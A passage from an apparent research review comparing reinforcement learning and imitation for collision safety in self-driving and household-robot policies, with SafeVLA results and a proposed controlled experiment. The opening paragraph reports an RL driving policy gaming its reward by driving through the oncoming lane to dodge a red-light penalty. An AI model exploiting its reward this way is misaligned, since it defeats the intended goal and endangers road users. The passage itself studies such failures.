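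Some of the policy's rule-breaking came from a loophole in the reward. In about 16% of the inspected red-light violations, the policy avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line through the oncoming lane. A human driver would not expect this manoeuvre, so it could cause collisions on a real road.

Researchers disagree about whether human data should correct such habits. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only for reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people, and adds a reward for behaving like a model of human drivers. *TerraZero* argues against imitation losses in self-play because they tie the policy to recorded behaviour and limit what it can discover. The Waymo results support using some human data, at least with a reward as simple as the one used there.

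### A cost limit for household robots

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied constrained RL to a vision-language-action model that controls a mobile robot with an arm. They trained it in simulated homes, drawn from 150,000 layouts, to find objects, pick them up, or do both. Each violation of any of five rules costs one point. The rules cover:

- collisions in tight corners
- collisions with objects that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
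- damage to fragile things near the target
- knocking down precariously placed objects
- contact with dangerous equipment, such as a lit stove

Zhang and colleagues started with SPOC, a policy trained by imitation. FLaRe, an earlier method, improves SPOC with RL that rewards only task success. Zhang and colleagues instead used a multiplier to limit the average cost to 20% of FLaRe's, or about 2.3 points per run on the search task. The table gives each policy's average cost and its success rate on the search task.

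| Training | Search success | Search cost | Pick-up cost | Search and pick-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 43.0% | 13.5 | 10.3 | 14.0 |
| Imitation, then RL for success | 82.2% | 12.4 | 7.1 | 43.4 |
| The same RL with a fixed penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 | 7.5 | 18.2 |
| Imitation, then RL with a cost limit | 86.5% | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the cost limit reduced violations by 84% compared with FLaRe and slightly increased success. It also eliminated the worst runs, so none had a cost above 10. Better perception didn't make imitation safe. A version of SPOC given the true positions of objects succeeded in 84.9% of searches but had an average cost of 17.5.

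Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in the scenes, first separately and then together. The average search cost rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2. They describe the effect on safety as limited, which is fair compared with FLaRe's cost of 12.4 in unchanged scenes. But the policy exceeded the limit of 2.3 in all four tests, so meeting the limit in training did not guarantee meeting it when the scenes looked different.

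They didn't report those visual tests for the other policies, but they compared all three when instructions used synonyms. FLaRe's cost more than tripled to 41.5, while imitation's fell from 13.5 to 11.4 and the constrained policy's rose to 2.5. In a separate test on 81 kinds of places, including shops and hospitals, the average costs were 14.4 for imitation, 10.5 for FLaRe and 1.0 for the constrained policy. The constrained policy kept its cost low in these unfamiliar places, but it succeeded much less often, in only 39% of searches.

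On impossible tasks, FLaRe had a safety cost of 71.7, compared with 14.6 for the imitation policy and 2.2 for the constrained policy. FLaRe kept moving and hitting things, while the constrained policy usually explored for a while and then stopped. Stopping is a good response for a robot in a kitchen but would be a poor one for a car on a motorway.

In another, less convincing test, the constrained policy rarely broke five rules it hadn't trained on, such as those against hitting walls or getting stuck in doorways. But the original rules covered 95% to 100% of the violations of each new rule, so the robot had mostly trained on the same mistakes. The policy also avoided obstacles on a real two-armed robot, as it had in simulation, but the team reported no collision rate.

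*ShieldVLA* (2026) uses the cost signal to train a reachability critic. The policy pursues reward only in states the critic scores as safe and switches to recovery near danger. Across five benchmarks, its cumulative safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts collision risk in runs generated by a learned video model, so the policy can train on those runs under a cost limit.

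### Success without a collision count

Many comparisons of RL and imitation in unfamiliar scenes measure only success. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, to put objects into containers in simulation. They trained one to imitate 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, and using more, up to 64,000, gave no further improvement. They trained the other on 140 demonstrations and then with RL, using a reward of 0.1 for holding the right object and 1 for placing it.

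The two versions did about equally well in familiar scenes, but the RL version did 42.6% better with unfamiliar objects and tables. RL had no clear advantage when only the scene's appearance changed, a moderate advantage with new objects, and its largest advantage when objects or the robot started in new positions or an object moved partway through the task.

Liu and colleagues attribute this last advantage to wider coverage. During training, the RL policy moved through more of the workspace and learned to recover from failed grasps, while the planner's demonstrations followed similar paths and probably contained no recoveries. Demonstrations with deliberate mistakes and corrections might have narrowed the gap, but the study didn't test this.

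RL doesn't always help with unfamiliar scenes. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) added an RL stage to π0.5 that rewarded success on the training scenes and instructions. Scores on two sets of generalisation tests stayed within 4 points of their pre-RL values. Changing the demonstrations produced larger gains, most of which remained after the same RL stage.

Neither study counted collisions, and success rates can be a poor indicator of how often a policy collides. In the hardware test of X-Safe by Beaudin and colleagues, the unfiltered arm hit the unfamiliar obstacle in every run, but its success rate was only 12 percentage points lower than in runs without it.

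### Where the advantage comes from

Policies trained with RL often differ from cloned ones in several ways at once. They train in closed loop, meaning their own actions determine what they see next. They may also receive a collision signal and train on harder scenes. Any of these differences could explain a lower collision rate.

Closed-loop training helps even without a reward. On the hardest 1% of Waymo's driving scenarios, closed-loop imitation failed 27% less often than behavior cloning, presumably because practice in simulation reduced the build-up of small errors. Large-scale self-play doesn't require RL either. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a method based on DAgger to train a camera-based driving policy among copies of itself.

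Training with RL for task success alone did little for safety in the SafeVLA experiments. It reduced the safety cost only from 13.5 to 12.4 on the search task and tripled it on the combined search and pick-up task, though the robot also succeeded far more often on the combined task. Adding a fixed penalty lowered the safety cost on the search task to 4.8, and replacing the penalty with a cost limit lowered it to 1.9. In Waymo's experiments, a penalty that began 1 m away led to fewer failures than one that applied only when the car hit something or left the road. These results are good evidence that the collision signal matters more than RL itself.

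Harder training scenes made a similarly large difference. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the same cost limit in one-room homes without the staged hazards, the search cost was 5.0, slightly worse than with a fixed penalty in the full set of homes. At Waymo, cloning on all 6.4 million segments gave a 9.74% failure rate on the hardest 1%, and cloning on only the 400,000 hardest segments reduced it to 5.79% without any RL. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* reports that training on generated scenarios reduced collisions in both ordinary scenes and unfamiliar ones held back for testing.

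Hard scenes are scarce, however, and cloning needs many of them. With only the 40,000 hardest segments for training, cloning's failure rate rose again to 7.66%, compared with 3.61% for combined training. This is the clearest sign that interaction helps where demonstrations are scarce.

None of these comparisons changes only one thing. Waymo's closed-loop imitation and combined training use different learning algorithms as well as different signals, and the one-room homes lacked variety as well as hazards. A cleaner experiment would start every version from the same pretrained policy and use one simulator with reactive traffic. It would compare five kinds of training:

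| Training | Practises in simulation | Learns from | Collision signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | No | Expert's actions | No |
| DAgger | Yes | Expert's actions | No |
| DAgger with extra weight on steps before a collision | Yes | Expert's actions | Yes |
| RL for task success | Yes | Reward | No |
| RL with a collision penalty | Yes | Reward | Yes |

Researchers would run each version once on an ordinary mix of scenes and once on an equally large mix of hard ones, with the same number of simulated steps for every version that practises. They would test rare situations by including only ten examples of one hazard, such as a child running into the road, and unfamiliar situations by leaving out another hazard entirely, such as a cyclist appearing from behind a van.

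If DAgger with the extra weighting had as few collisions as RL with a penalty, the advantage would come from practice and the collision signal, and RL would be only one way to use them. If RL with a penalty did clearly better, especially with the cyclist, some of the advantage would come from RL itself. About 2,000 independent test scenes per policy would be needed to distinguish failure rates of 2.6% and 4.2%, the rates for combined training and closed-loop imitation on Waymo's hardest scenes. Researchers would also need to report how far the car travels, since a car that barely moves can avoid most collisions.
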